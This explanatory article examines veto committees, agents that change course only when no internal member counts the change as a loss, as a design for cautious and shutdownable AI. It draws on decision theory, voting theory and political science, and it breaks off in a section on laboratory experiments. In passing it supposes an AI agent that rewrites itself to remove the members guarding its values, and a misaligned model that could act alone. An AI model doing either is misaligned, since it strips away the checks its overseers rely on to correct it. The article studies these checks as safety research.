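# Veto committees as a design for cautious AI agents

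## What is a veto committee, and why might it make an AI agent cautious?

A veto committee is an agent made up of several parts, each with its own goal, that changes something only if none of the parts counts the change as a loss. The idea comes from the theory of choice, where economists and philosophers use it to describe people and markets that tend to stay as they are. Some writers on AI safety have since taken it up as a design. It appeals to them because one part of a system can push for results while the others block any change that would damage what they are meant to protect.

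In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, such as a thermostat or a company. A utility function usually represents this goal by giving every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each number by the outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest total. A subagent is part of a larger agent but has its own utility function, and the members of a veto committee are subagents.

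Programmers use the word "sub-agent" differently. Willison (2025) describes one as a second language-model agent that the main agent starts with a fresh context to solve a single problem and return the answer. This kind of sub-agent has no veto and no goal that competes with the main agent's.

### Two members and one pizza

John Wentworth introduced the standard illustration in a 2019 essay, "Why Subagents?". Two members share a pizza. One cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. Each member's utility is 1 if its topping is on the pizza and 0 if it isn't.

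| Current pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Changes the committee accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 | to pepperoni, to mushroom, to both |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 | to both |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 | to both |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 | none |

The status quo is the pizza the pair already has. If it is a pepperoni pizza and someone offers mushroom in exchange, the pepperoni member would fall from 1 to 0, so it vetoes the trade and the pair keeps its pizza. The mushroom member likewise vetoes trading a mushroom pizza for pepperoni. The pizza the pair ends up with can therefore depend on the order of the offers. Starting from plain cheese, the committee takes whichever single topping is offered first and then will not trade it for the other, so two identical committees can end up with different pizzas.

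The committee can't rank pepperoni against mushroom, which is different from being indifferent between them, and much of the theory depends on that difference. Formal definitions, such as those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, start from the relation "at least as good as". An agent prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. It is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is at least as good as the other, the agent has incomplete preferences. For the committee, "at least as good" means that every member scores the option at least as high. Some member scores pepperoni lower than mushroom and another scores it higher, so neither topping is at least as good as the other.

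Indifference and the committee's lack of preference also lead to different behaviour. An indifferent agent will swap one pizza for the other and back again for free, and adding a penny to either offer is enough to make the agent prefer it. The committee refuses to swap in either direction, even with the penny, because a penny does not make up for a lost topping. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an essay on AI agents that allow people to switch them off, uses "no preference" in this sense, meaning that the agent will not give up either option to gain the other. This is different from choosing between them at random.

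A single utility function can't represent the committee's preferences even if it gives unranked options equal utility. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) shows this with another pair of eaters. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy; John's are 2, 3 and 1. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the reverse, so mushroom and anchovy would have equal utility. David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni and John vetoes the reverse, so anchovy and pepperoni would also have equal utility. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, yet both David and John prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

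Individuals can have incomplete preferences too, and these are not necessarily a defect. Most applications of preference logic assume completeness, but according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people neither have nor need complete preferences in many everyday cases. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* traces the formal study of incomplete preferences to Robert Aumann's work in 1962, and cites philosophers who think them appropriate in some circumstances.

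### The voting rule

Let x be the status quo, y a proposed change, and uᵢ the utility function of committee member i. The committee may move from x to y only if uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every member. Any member who prefers x vetoes the change, and a single veto keeps the committee at x.

The sign is "greater than or equal to", so an indifferent member lets the change through. For example, the mushroom member neither gains nor loses when the pair moves from plain cheese to pepperoni, so it allows the move. If every member had to gain, the committee would reject the pepperoni even though it makes no member worse off, and the only change in the table it would approve is the one from plain cheese straight to both toppings.

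A change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off is a Pareto improvement. The voting rule permits every Pareto improvement, and it also permits a change to which every member is indifferent, though the committee has no reason to make one. A designer can require a Pareto improvement, so that the committee stays put when all its members are indifferent. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) presents an almost identical rule for people who already have something when they choose, and avoids the case of indifference by never giving two options the same score on every criterion.

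The rule looks cautious for two reasons. First, adding a member can only shrink the list of permitted changes or leave it the same, because each change must then satisfy one more condition. Second, the size of a gain doesn't affect whether a change is permitted. An agent that adds up its members' utilities will take pepperoni away from one member if another gains enough from the swap, but in a veto committee even a small loss to the pepperoni member blocks it. The designer also avoids the hard problem of putting utilities on a common scale, which adding them up requires so that one goal does not dominate the rest. Under a veto, doubling every number on one member's scale doesn't change its votes.

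### What the safety hope takes for granted

The hope for safety is that the committee makes no change that any member counts as a loss.

An agent with a single goal has no other objective to veto a harmful plan. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert (2021) make this point about reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from rewards, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. An AI that pursues only human happiness might shut people up in a pleasant "gilded cage". If it also has human autonomy as an objective, the cage counts as a loss. Each objective, they write, "serves as a 'safety objective' against each of the others". On this view, no committee member needs to be wise or even benign by itself, as long as some other member objects to the harmful ways of reaching its goal.

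This hope assumes, however, that everything worth protecting has a member that cares about it. If nobody on the pizza committee minds the price, the committee will pay any sum for the second topping. The member's utility function also has to measure the right thing. A member that scored autonomy by the number of choices a person makes in a day would approve a plan to imprison people and give them many trivial choices. Similarly, to protect an off switch, somebody must write a utility function that treats every way of disabling the switch as a loss. A veto committee therefore still faces the old problem of specifying a goal, though on a smaller scale, which is a real advantage.

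Members vote based on forecasts, so a member can veto only the harm it expects. If all the members rely on the same model of the world, one error in that model can mislead them all. Each member also judges loss against the status quo, so the rule protects the status quo even when it is harmful. For example, a committee in charge of a leaking tank may leave it leaking if the repair would make any member worse off.

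The veto must also cover everything the agent does. Smith and colleagues warn that an agent whose values conflict strongly might have an incentive to modify or eliminate some of them. A member that foresaw this would presumably vote against its own removal, but the veto can't protect it if the agent can rewrite itself without a vote.

### Three meanings of the name

Writers apply the idea of a committee to the behaviour of existing systems, to the internal workings of a single artificial agent, and to groups of separate AI models. An argument that works for one of these can fail for the others.

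The descriptive use is the oldest. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, replaced the standard assumption of complete preferences in the theory of choice under uncertainty with an assumption of inertia: the chooser leaves the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. Masatlioglu and Ok wanted to explain status-quo bias, the tendency to keep the current state because it is current. They cite a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, in which about half of the participants chose one good over another when they started with neither, but around 90 percent kept that good when they started with it. In the strictest version of their model, the chooser compares each option with the status quo on several criteria and rejects any option that does worse on even one. From outside, the chooser seems attached to the status quo, though none of its criteria refer to it, just as neither member of the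 pizza committee cares which pizza came first.

Wentworth came to the idea from finance. He wanted to know what utility function the world's markets maximise, because well-known theorems suggest that any system that cannot be exploited must behave as if it had one. In 2019 he concluded that a market has none. Each trader refuses trades that leave it worse off, and what the market as a whole will accept depends on how earlier trades have distributed the wealth. He argued that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences that do not run in a circle, and he guessed that human behaviour might also fit the model. He was modelling markets and people, and did not offer the committee as a way to build a safe machine. By 2023 he had changed his mind about whether such a committee would stay as it is.

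Describing a chooser as a committee does not imply that it contains one. When economists represent one chooser by several utility functions, they may mean that the chooser consists of several agents or that it is one person unsure of her future tastes, as *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) explains. Both would produce the same choices, so evidence that people choose like a committee would tell us little about whether a machine with real vetoes inside it would be safe.

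To use a veto committee as a design, an engineer writes several utility functions and has one agent test each plan against all of them. The idea moved gradually from describing preferences to designing agents. Smith and colleagues argue for giving AI systems more than one objective, and mention a "consensus-based committee" only in passing, as an existing model of preferences that depend on history. Their own experiments used a gentler rule that penalised losses heavily but did not forbid them, because they did not want an agent that does nothing whenever every option involves a trade-off.

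Writers on AI safety forums have proposed actual vetoes. In one scheme, a planner suggests plans, and two other members, a "wanter" and an "unwanter", must both approve a plan before the agent acts; otherwise it does nothing. The payoffs lead the wanter to approve only if the plan's chance of reaching the target is at least w, and the unwanter to approve only if that chance is at most a higher figure, n. With w at 60 percent and n at 90, the agent carries out a plan that is 80 percent likely to work and rejects one that is certain to work. This is meant to rule out the extreme measures that near-certainty might require. However, neither member scores side effects, so a destructive plan with an 80 percent chance of success would pass.

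Other forum writers propose dividing control of each decision among several whole models, each with a veto, so that one misaligned model could not act alone. The closest formal research is *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025). Its procedure picks one of several generative models at random, draws a candidate output from it, and checks how probable that output is under every model in the group. The procedure is more likely to release outputs to which several models give similar probabilities. If no candidate passes within a set number of rounds, it abstains, returning nothing. The models need no goals, because the procedure uses only their probabilities, and abstaining replaces the status quo as the default. The protection depends on some models being safe even if others are not, which is harder to count on when all the members are parts of one network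 and learned from the same data.

The user of this procedure also chooses how many of the models the safety guarantee should rely on. If that number is one, the decision depends on the lowest probability that any model assigns to an output, so any model can veto an output by giving it a probability of zero. The risk then stays within a fixed multiple of the safest model's risk, but Kalai and colleagues point out that one hostile model can force the whole system to abstain.

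## What can a veto committee want, and how does it choose?

Wentworth argues that a committee used in place of a single utility function can have any preferences that do not run in a circle. This holds when there are finitely many options and no uncertainty.

### From preferences to members

Suppose an agent lives in one of four flats, A, B, C and D. It would leave A for C or D, and B for D, but would refuse every other move. We can draw an arrow from each flat to every flat the agent would leave it for. The agent prefers flat Y to flat X if a path of arrows leads from X to Y. Its preferences are acyclic if no path returns to its starting point.

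Acyclic preferences always fit inside a single ranking. To build it, we put a flat with no arrow pointing to it at the bottom, cross it off, and repeat with the remaining flats, placing each above the last. Such a flat always exists, because otherwise we could trace arrows backwards forever, and with only four flats that would mean going round a cycle. In the finished ranking, every arrow points upwards. However, the ranking also orders pairs that the agent does not rank, such as B and C.

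A second ranking with B and C in the opposite order cancels this out, and such a ranking always exists. Adding an arrow from B to C cannot create a circle, because a circle would need a path from C back to B, and the agent would then already prefer B to C. Sorting the flats with the extra arrow puts C above B, and sorting them with the opposite arrow puts B above C. The committee is built by repeating this for every pair the agent does not rank and making each ranking the utility function of one member. All the members then agree wherever the agent has a preference, and at least two disagree wherever it has none, so a unanimous vote reproduces the agent's preferences exactly.

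The flats have three unranked pairs, so this recipe produces up to six members, but two are enough.

| Current flat | Member 1 | Member 2 | Moves the committee accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | to C, to D |
| B | 3 | 1 | to D |
| C | 2 | 4 | none |
| D | 4 | 3 | none |

The two scores can be plotted on a graph, with member 1's score on the horizontal axis and member 2's on the vertical axis. The committee never moves left or down. Flat C, at (2, 4), is above flat B, at (3, 1), but also to its left, so member 1 vetoes a move from B to C.

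The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of committee members that can reproduce it. For the flats it is two, because a single member would rank every pair, and these preferences leave at least one pair unranked.

Other preferences need more members. Imagine pizzas with one or two of three toppings, pepperoni, mushroom and olives, and an agent that accepts a new pizza if it keeps every topping the agent already has, and otherwise refuses. The agent will not trade a pepperoni pizza for one with mushroom and olives, so some member must score the pepperoni pizza higher. Likewise, some member must score a mushroom pizza above one with pepperoni and olives. One member cannot do both. Adding a topping never lowers any member's score, because the agent accepts that trade, so a member that did both would have to score pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above pepperoni.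 The same argument applies to olives, so each topping needs its own member. An engineer who wants this kind of protection for ten separate things needs ten members.

Finding the smallest committee that could have produced an agent's choices is harder. A computer can quickly check whether two members would be enough, but for three or more the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

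### Why nobody can lead the committee in a circle

An agent whose preferences run in a circle can lose money without limit. Suppose it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a penny each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. A trader can move it from A to B to C and back to A, collect three pennies, and start again.

No trader can do this to a veto committee. Each trade it accepts leaves every member's score the same or higher, so no series of trades can lower a member's score. If the committee ended up with its original pizza and three pennies fewer, any member that cares about money would have a lower score, so it would have vetoed at least one of the trades. The argument holds only if at least one member cares about money, and it doesn't cover the gains the committee misses by refusing trades.

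An agent might keep x when offered y, keep y when offered z, and keep z when offered x. Masatlioglu and Ok point out that these refusals don't form a cycle, though they can look like one, because the agent never moves from the option it has.

By the same reasoning, nobody can get a harmful change past the committee by splitting it into small steps. If every member accepts a move from x to y and then a move from y to z, every member would also have accepted a direct move from x to z.

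This protection disappears if members ignore small losses. An engineer who worries that measurement noise will trigger vetoes might let each member ignore any loss below half a point. Ten changes that each take 0.4 points from a member would then all pass, for a total loss of four points.

### Choices that depend on history

The pizza committee's final choice depended on the order of the offers, although its members' preferences never changed. In other agents, the preferences themselves seem to depend on the past. For example, a traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we record only the cities being compared, the traveller's preferences look circular, because each city is preferred to the other.

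The circle goes away if we describe each city together with where the traveller came from. New York becomes "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia", and Boston splits the same way. The traveller's preferences over these fuller descriptions are acyclic, so a committee can represent them. The traveller cannot move between the two versions of New York, because nobody can change where they came from. The traveller's origin is a hidden part of the state, and for an AI agent that hidden part might be its memory.

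Adding hidden state also makes the result's conditions easier to meet, perhaps too easy. For example, an agent might go round a circle of trades once, lose three pennies, remember the loss and refuse to go round again. Because its memory has changed, its full state never repeats, so a committee can represent its behaviour even though it lost money. An observer who may add hidden state after the fact can explain almost any behaviour this way. We can therefore test the claim that an agent chooses like a committee only if we decide in advance what counts as its state.

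### When outcomes are uncertain

The 2019 essay with the pizza committee dealt only with choices whose outcomes are known and left uncertainty as an open problem, much of which economists had already solved. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility, suggested that an agent unable to compare every pair of options might need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop the idea.

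In 1962, Robert Aumann looked for a single utility function consistent with every preference the agent has. Such a function also ranks options that the agent does not, so nobody can recover the agent's preferences from it. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) instead uses a set of functions, which keeps all the information about those preferences.

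Their theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. It applies to an agent whose preferences over lotteries are transitive, so that if p is at least as good as q and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. The preferences must also meet two standard conditions:

- Independence: if p is at least as good as q, it stays so when the same chance of some other lottery replaces part of each.
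- Continuity: if one series of lotteries is at least as good as another at every step, and each series approaches a limit, then the limits keep that order.

Write u(p) for the average of the utility function u over the outcomes of lottery p. Dubra and colleagues proved that the agent meets these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U.

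These are the usual conditions for an agent that maximises one expected utility, except that completeness is dropped and continuity is slightly stronger. Dropping completeness replaces the single utility function with a committee, which may be infinitely large. When there are infinitely many outcomes, the result depends on technical conditions. The proof by Dubra and colleagues needs the outcomes to form a compact space, and Leonetti (2025) answered a question they had left open by showing that a similar result fails when there are uncountably many outcomes.

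A coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom is worth 0.5 to each member of the pizza committee. The committee would trade a plain cheese pizza for the coin toss, since cheese is worth 0 to both members. It would not trade a pepperoni pizza for it, because the pepperoni member would drop from 1 to 0.5.

When outcomes are uncertain, the veto protects each member's average score across the possible outcomes, not the score it actually ends up with. Suppose a member counts the fish in a lake that now holds 1,000. A plan has a 90 percent chance of raising the number to 1,200 and a 10 percent chance of killing them all. The average is 1,080, so the member approves. A member that stopped counting at 1,000 would get an average of 900 and veto the plan. Only the order of a member's scores affects its votes when outcomes are certain, but the spacing between them also matters when there is risk. If an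 engineer gets the spacing wrong, the member can approve gambles with the thing it is meant to protect.

### Bewley's extra assumption

Dubra and colleagues assume that the agent knows the probabilities. Bewley's model is for an agent that has one utility function but cannot settle on a single probability for each event. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, write it as follows, where f and g are two plans, s is a possible state of the world, and P is the set of probability distributions the agent considers plausible:

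f is at least as good as g if and only if Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every p in P.

Each distribution in P acts like a committee member that has the same tastes as the others but makes a different forecast.

Kurata and Nakamura give the example of a politician, Ann, who is weighing a reform. Keeping the present policy gives her a utility of 0. The reform gives her 30 if it turns out well and −70 if it turns out badly. She thinks the chance of the good outcome could be anything from 20 to 80 percent. Her expected utility from the reform therefore ranges from −50 to 10, and is positive only when that chance is above 70 percent, so she cannot rank the two policies. If she learned that the chance was at least 75 percent, she would prefer the reform.

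Ann's lack of a preference does not determine what she will do. She could toss a coin, or she could choose the policy with the better worst case. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, she keeps the present policy, but inertia does not follow from incomplete preferences. Ortoleva (2008) explains in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* that Bewley assumes both and derives the rule about probability distributions from them.

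Inertia also differs from avoiding risk, because an agent with inertia keeps a risky status quo just as it keeps a safe one. If the reform were already in force, a politician who compared worst cases would repeal it, since repeal gives 0 and the reform's worst case is −50. Ann would keep it under inertia. Ortoleva cites an experiment by Roca and colleagues in which people who already held a bet with unknown odds tended to keep it when offered a bet with known odds.

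Incomplete preferences alone do not make an agent cautious. Suppose an agent has the pizza committee's preferences but breaks every deadlock by adding up the toppings, giving mushroom slightly more weight. It never chooses a pizza that both members consider worse than another on offer, yet it will swap pepperoni for mushroom at the first opportunity. An agent that moves freely between unranked options can even end up worse off than it started. It might trade a pepperoni pizza and a drink for a mushroom pizza, and then trade the mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza without the drink. Only inertia prevents this, unless the agent remembers what it gave up.

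Ortoleva reasons in the opposite direction. He starts with an agent that shows status-quo bias: if it is willing to move from one option to another, it strictly prefers the new option once it has it. With a few further conditions, he shows that the agent must act as if it had a set of plausible distributions. It leaves the status quo only for an option that is at least as good under all of them and better under at least one. This kind of status-quo bias therefore implies that some options are unranked, but the converse does not hold.

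### Choosing among permitted changes

The veto rule determines which changes the committee may make. When several pass, the committee needs another way to choose one. In *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), Masatlioglu and Ok developed a theory of choice that covers both steps. In 2013 they found a simpler set of conditions, which is equivalent to the original set when there are finitely many options.

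The first condition, ordinary consistency, is that removing options the agent did not choose does not change its choice, as long as the status quo stays the same. The second, status quo bias, is that if the agent would choose an option when something else is the status quo, that option is its only choice when it is the status quo.

The last condition limits the influence of a very bad status quo. Masatlioglu and Ok describe someone with job offers in Boston and San Diego who will be homeless if she turns both down. She would never choose homelessness, so having it as the default should not affect which job she takes. They cite an experiment in which 75 to 85 percent of participants satisfied this condition, but they admit that the condition may be too strict. If her default were a job in New York that she was sure to leave, living on the East Coast might still affect how she compares the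 two offers.

Someone who meets all three conditions chooses as if she scored every option on several criteria and picked the one with the highest total. If she has a status quo, she first applies the veto rule, then picks the option with the highest total from those left.

Suppose two members give the status quo scores of (1, 1), and the alternatives score (1, 9), (5, 4) and (12, 0). The last alternative has the highest total, but the second member vetoes it. The committee then chooses (1, 9), with a total of 10, over (5, 4), with a total of 9. If we multiply all of the first member's scores by ten, the votes stay the same, but the totals become 19 and 54, so the committee chooses the other option.

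The second step therefore brings back the problem of putting goals on a common scale, which the veto seemed to avoid. The problem is less serious here, since neither choice makes a member worse off than the status quo. But the choice can be hard to undo, because once the committee is at (1, 9), the second member will veto any move to (5, 4). Ortoleva's model allows other ways of picking, as long as the chosen measure rises whenever an option does better under some plausible forecast and no worse under the rest. An engineer still has to decide how much one member's gain counts against another's.

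### When a voting rule must contain vetoes

A result from voting theory suggests that vetoes are hard to avoid. Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine individual rankings of at least three options into one collective ranking. He required a rule to work for every combination of individual rankings, to respect unanimous preferences, and to compare any two options using only how individuals rank those two. He proved that if the collective ranking must also be complete and transitive, one individual is a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

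In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969–70, Gibbard (2014) let collective indifference be intransitive, so that society could be indifferent between x and y and between y and z while preferring x to z. He found that the rule for combining individual preferences must then give power to an oligarchy. This group gets its way whenever it is unanimous, and any member can stop society from preferring an option that member likes less. He called it a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the old Polish parliament, where a single deputy could block a decision.

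John Weymark later kept transitivity but dropped completeness, and again found an oligarchy. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, compare the two results with three voters who rank the options x-y-z, y-x-z and x-z-y from best to worst. All three prefer x to z, but they disagree about y. If everyone belongs to the oligarchy, Gibbard's version makes society indifferent between y and each of the others. In Weymark's version, society does not rank y against either of them, just as the pizza committee does not rank pepperoni against mushroom.

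Vetoes remain even if we require only that the committee's strict preferences never form a cycle. Blair and Pollak (1982) showed that when there are more options than voters, at least one voter must be able to veto a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that some voter can veto approaches 100 percent. An AI agent run by a committee usually has far more options than committee members.

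Despite these theorems, an engineer can avoid vetoes by rejecting Arrow's conditions. An engineer who writes the members' utility functions does not need a rule that works for every conceivable set of members. Utility functions also measure how large a gain or loss is, whereas Arrow's rules use only rankings. An agent that adds up its members' utilities uses these sizes and gives no member a veto. The theorems apply to an engineer who does not trust the sizes and wants a rule that will still work if the members change. That engineer has to choose which members get a veto. The choice ranges from a single member, which amounts to using one utility function, to all of them, which is a veto committee.

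Duddy and Piggins look for a middle course by letting collective preference come in degrees. If two of three voters prefer x to y, then society does too, to degree two thirds. One objector can keep the degree below 1 but cannot reduce it to 0. They show that such a rule can satisfy Arrow's conditions if transitivity is defined weakly enough. An agent would still need a rule for acting on a preference of degree two thirds.

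### What behaviour can reveal about the members

All of these results start from preferences or choices and derive a committee from them. The obvious objection is that many different committees could make the same choices, and so could some agents with no members.

Suppose an agent has an apple, a banana or a cherry, and always keeps the one it has. Two members that rank the fruit in exactly opposite orders would explain this, and there are three such pairs. For lotteries, Dubra and colleagues worked out which committees would produce the same choices. Adding a member whose utility function is a weighted sum of the others', with no negative weights, never changes the result of a vote, so an observer cannot count the members by watching the agent. For example, a third pizza eater who likes pepperoni and mushroom equally would never veto anything that the first two accept.

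The agent may also have no members. *Costly switching from a status quo* describes a single agent with one utility function and a cost for switching. If pepperoni and mushroom are both worth 5 to it and switching costs 1, it keeps whichever pizza it has, just as the committee does. Offering money can distinguish some of these cases. The agent with switching costs will swap if the money is worth more than 1 to it, while members that care only about toppings will refuse any sum. But if the members also valued money, they would swap for enough of it. An agent might also fail to rank two options because it lacks the information or time to compare them.

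Observing an agent's choices can still falsify the hypothesis that it acts as a veto committee. If the agent makes a cycle of trades that leaves it with less of something it demonstrably values, no committee with fixed scores can explain its choices, unless the observer allows for hidden state.

Some argue that evolution or training would favour real subagents, because changing one member's goal still leaves a system whose preferences cannot form a cycle, whereas most changes to other designs would allow cycles. This is a conjecture about how such systems develop, and testing it would require looking inside them.

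The objection matters most for trained networks. If a network only chooses as a committee would, it may have no part to inspect and no member whose removal would lift a veto, and further training could change the pattern without removing anything recognisable. An engineer who writes the utility functions does not have this problem, though even a deliberate design may not contain separate agents. A program can calculate how much each member would gain from a change, find the smallest gain, and refuse the change if that gain is negative. It makes the same choices as a committee of separate AI models with the same scores, as long as those models only vote. Unlike the scores in the program, separate models might also be able to bargain with one another.

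## Does a veto for every member lead to inaction?

Since each added member can only shrink the list of permitted changes, a large enough veto committee might do nothing. How large it must be depends on how much the members' goals conflict and how the agent generates proposals.

### How fast approval falls

Suppose someone proposes a change at random and each member, independently of the others, has an even chance of approving it. Two members both approve a quarter of the time, and three all approve an eighth of the time. For n members,

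P(all approve) = 2⁻ⁿ.

This is about 1 in 1,000 for ten members and one in a billion for thirty.

An even chance of approval may be too pessimistic, because a member may be indifferent to most changes and let those through. Suppose each member cares about one change in ten and dislikes half of those. Each member then approves 95 percent of proposals, and a committee of ten approves about 60 percent. A committee of a hundred would still approve only 0.6 percent.

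Shared interests make a bigger difference. Suppose every change harms all members equally and brings each a separate benefit, with the harm and benefits all drawn from the same probability distribution. A member approves if its benefit exceeds the shared harm, which happens half the time, as before. But all ten members approve whenever the harm is the smallest of the eleven values, which has a 1 in 11 chance. For n members, the chance is 1/(n + 1). Any two members' net gains have a correlation of 0.5 in this example, so moderate agreement raises a thirty-member committee's chance of approving a change from one in a billion to 1 in 31.

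Even slight conflict between members can prevent a committee from acting. If ten members divide a fixed budget, any new division leaves at least one of them with less, and that member vetoes it. Yet if the proposals treat the members symmetrically, the correlation between any two members' gains is only about −0.11. An engineer who compared the members in pairs might think their goals were almost unrelated and build a committee that can't approve any change.

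### Searching for a change that helps everyone

An AI agent can search for a change that every member will accept before proposing it. A planner that checks 5,000 random proposals has a 99 percent chance of finding one that ten independent members will all accept. With thirty members it would need to check billions, but a planner that knows what each member wants can avoid most of these checks.

Imagine that the agent controls d settings, such as the temperature, lighting and watering in a greenhouse. A small change to the settings is a short step in a space with d dimensions. Each member has a preferred direction, the one in which its score rises fastest. If gᵢ is the preferred direction of member i and v is the step, the member's score changes by roughly gᵢ · v, which is positive when the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. A small change that helps everyone is therefore a step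 v with

gᵢ · v > 0 for every member i.

Such a step exists only if all the preferred directions lie on the same side of some flat boundary through the status quo, or in mathematical terms, share a half-space. *From bocce to positivity* (2014) gives an equivalent test: the origin must lie outside the directions' convex hull. This means that no weighted average of the directions, with weights of zero or more, equals zero. Two members pass this test unless they want to move in exactly opposite directions. Three members in a plane fail it if their directions are 120 degrees apart.

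For random directions, a theorem by the mathematician J. G. Wendel gives the chance that a joint improvement exists. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, state it for n members and d dimensions, where n is greater than d:

P(joint improvement exists) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)].

Here C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n−1. If n is at most d, the probability is 1. If n = 2d, it is exactly 1/2. For ten members, the formula gives these values:

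| Settings the agent controls | Chance that some small change helps all ten members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 91% |
| 10 or more | 100% |

A random proposal has the same 1 in 1,024 chance of passing in every row, even though ten members in twenty dimensions always have a proposal that would benefit all of them. A planner that knows the members' preferred directions can find one by solving ten linear equations that set every member's gain to the same positive number.

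The formula comes from counting voting patterns. Each member has a border through the status quo that separates the steps it likes from those it dislikes. With ten members and two settings for the agent to control, the borders are ten lines through a single point, and they cut the plane into 20 wedges. Each wedge has its own pattern of yes and no votes, so 20 of the 1,024 possible patterns occur. If the members' preferred directions are random, every pattern is equally likely to be among the 20, so the chance that some step gets all ten votes is 20 in 1,024, or about 2 percent. With more settings, the borders cut the space into more regions, and once there are as many settings as members, every pattern occurs.

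The theorem has two conditions, and real goals can violate both. First, reversing any member's direction must leave the probabilities unchanged, so the members must have no tendency to agree or to clash. Second, no d of the directions may be linearly dependent, which rules out, for example, three directions in three-dimensional space that all lie in one plane. *From bocce to positivity* uses this example, in which the three borders cut space into six regions instead of eight. Two patterns of votes are therefore missing, and unanimous approval could be one of them. Adding settings also doesn't help if no member's score depends on them. If one member gives a warmer greenhouse a higher score, another gives a cooler one a higher score, and neither score depends on anything else, they will stay deadlocked however many other settings the agent controls.

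### Why deadlock returns

As the committee makes changes that every member likes, fewer such changes remain. Suppose two members are choosing where a robot should park. One wants it close to a charger, and the other wants it close to a door ten metres from the charger. The robot starts five metres from the midpoint between the charger and the door, straight out to the side. From there, the charger and the door lie at right angles to each other, so a small step in a random direction brings the robot closer to both a quarter of the time. At one metre from the midpoint, only 6 percent of random steps do, and at ten centimetres only 0.6 percent do. At the midpoint, the charger and the door are in opposite directions, so every step takes the robot further from at least one of them.

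The same thing happens to ten members in twenty dimensions, even though they would always have a joint improvement if their preferred directions were random. Suppose each member has an ideal point and wants the agent as close to it as possible. Ten points always fit into a flat slice of the space with at most nine dimensions, and all the members agree on moving towards that slice. But once the agent is inside the region that the ten points enclose, no step helps everyone. The preferred directions are no longer random, because the search has led the agent to a place where they cancel out.

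We should therefore expect a veto committee with a good planner to act often at first and then slow down. If the agent stops after making all the small improvements that leave no member worse off, it is working as intended, because the designer chose a veto to prevent any other changes. Stopping is a problem when the agent has not yet done anything useful, which is most likely when the members disagree about the few settings that matter for the task.

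Combining changes can break a deadlock. If one change gives two members +3 and −1 and another gives them −1 and +3, each change fails by itself, but together they give both members +2. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, use similar reasoning to defend unanimous voting against the charge that it blocks worthwhile projects. If a project's total benefits exceed its total costs, they argue, some version of it compensates the losers and could win everyone's support. This works only if the winners can give the losers something they value.

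### Evidence from committees of people

In political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of how governments change policy, a veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The theory predicts that policy changes less when there are more veto players or when their views are further apart, because the winset, the set of policies they all prefer to the status quo, is then smaller. Tsebelis found support for the prediction about differing views in 75 labour laws from 15 Western European countries, but later tests gave mixed results.

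In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) tested the theory on about 5,600 reform measures, collected from reports on 13 countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. They measured how far apart the parties in each government were on economic and social policy. Across all governments, this distance had no clear effect on the number of reforms.

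The result was different for minimal winning cabinets, coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. The predicted number of reforms in these cabinets fell from about 21 a year when the parties were closest together to 14 when they were furthest apart. These cabinets are the closest match to a veto committee because every party has a veto and the parties need nobody else's votes. In a larger coalition, the other parties can outvote one of the members, and a minority government also needs support from the opposition. Disagreement in minimal winning cabinets therefore reduced predicted reforms by about a third but did not stop them. However, parties can make deals and threaten to resign, which a committee member that only votes cannot do.

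Reform was also more common when the status quo was less satisfactory. Angelova and colleagues found about 26 percent more reforms in years when the economy shrank. The predicted number of reforms also rose from around 18 to 25 as the government's position moved further from the policies it had inherited. This fits the parked robot example, where the members agree on more steps when they start further from what they both want.

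In laboratory experiments, researchers can change the voting rule while keeping everything else the same. Miller and Vanberg asked groups of three Oxford students to divide £20. In each round, one randomly chosen player proposed a division and all three voted on it. If the proposal failed, the money shrank by 10 percent and another round began. Some groups needed two votes to pass a proposal and others needed all three.

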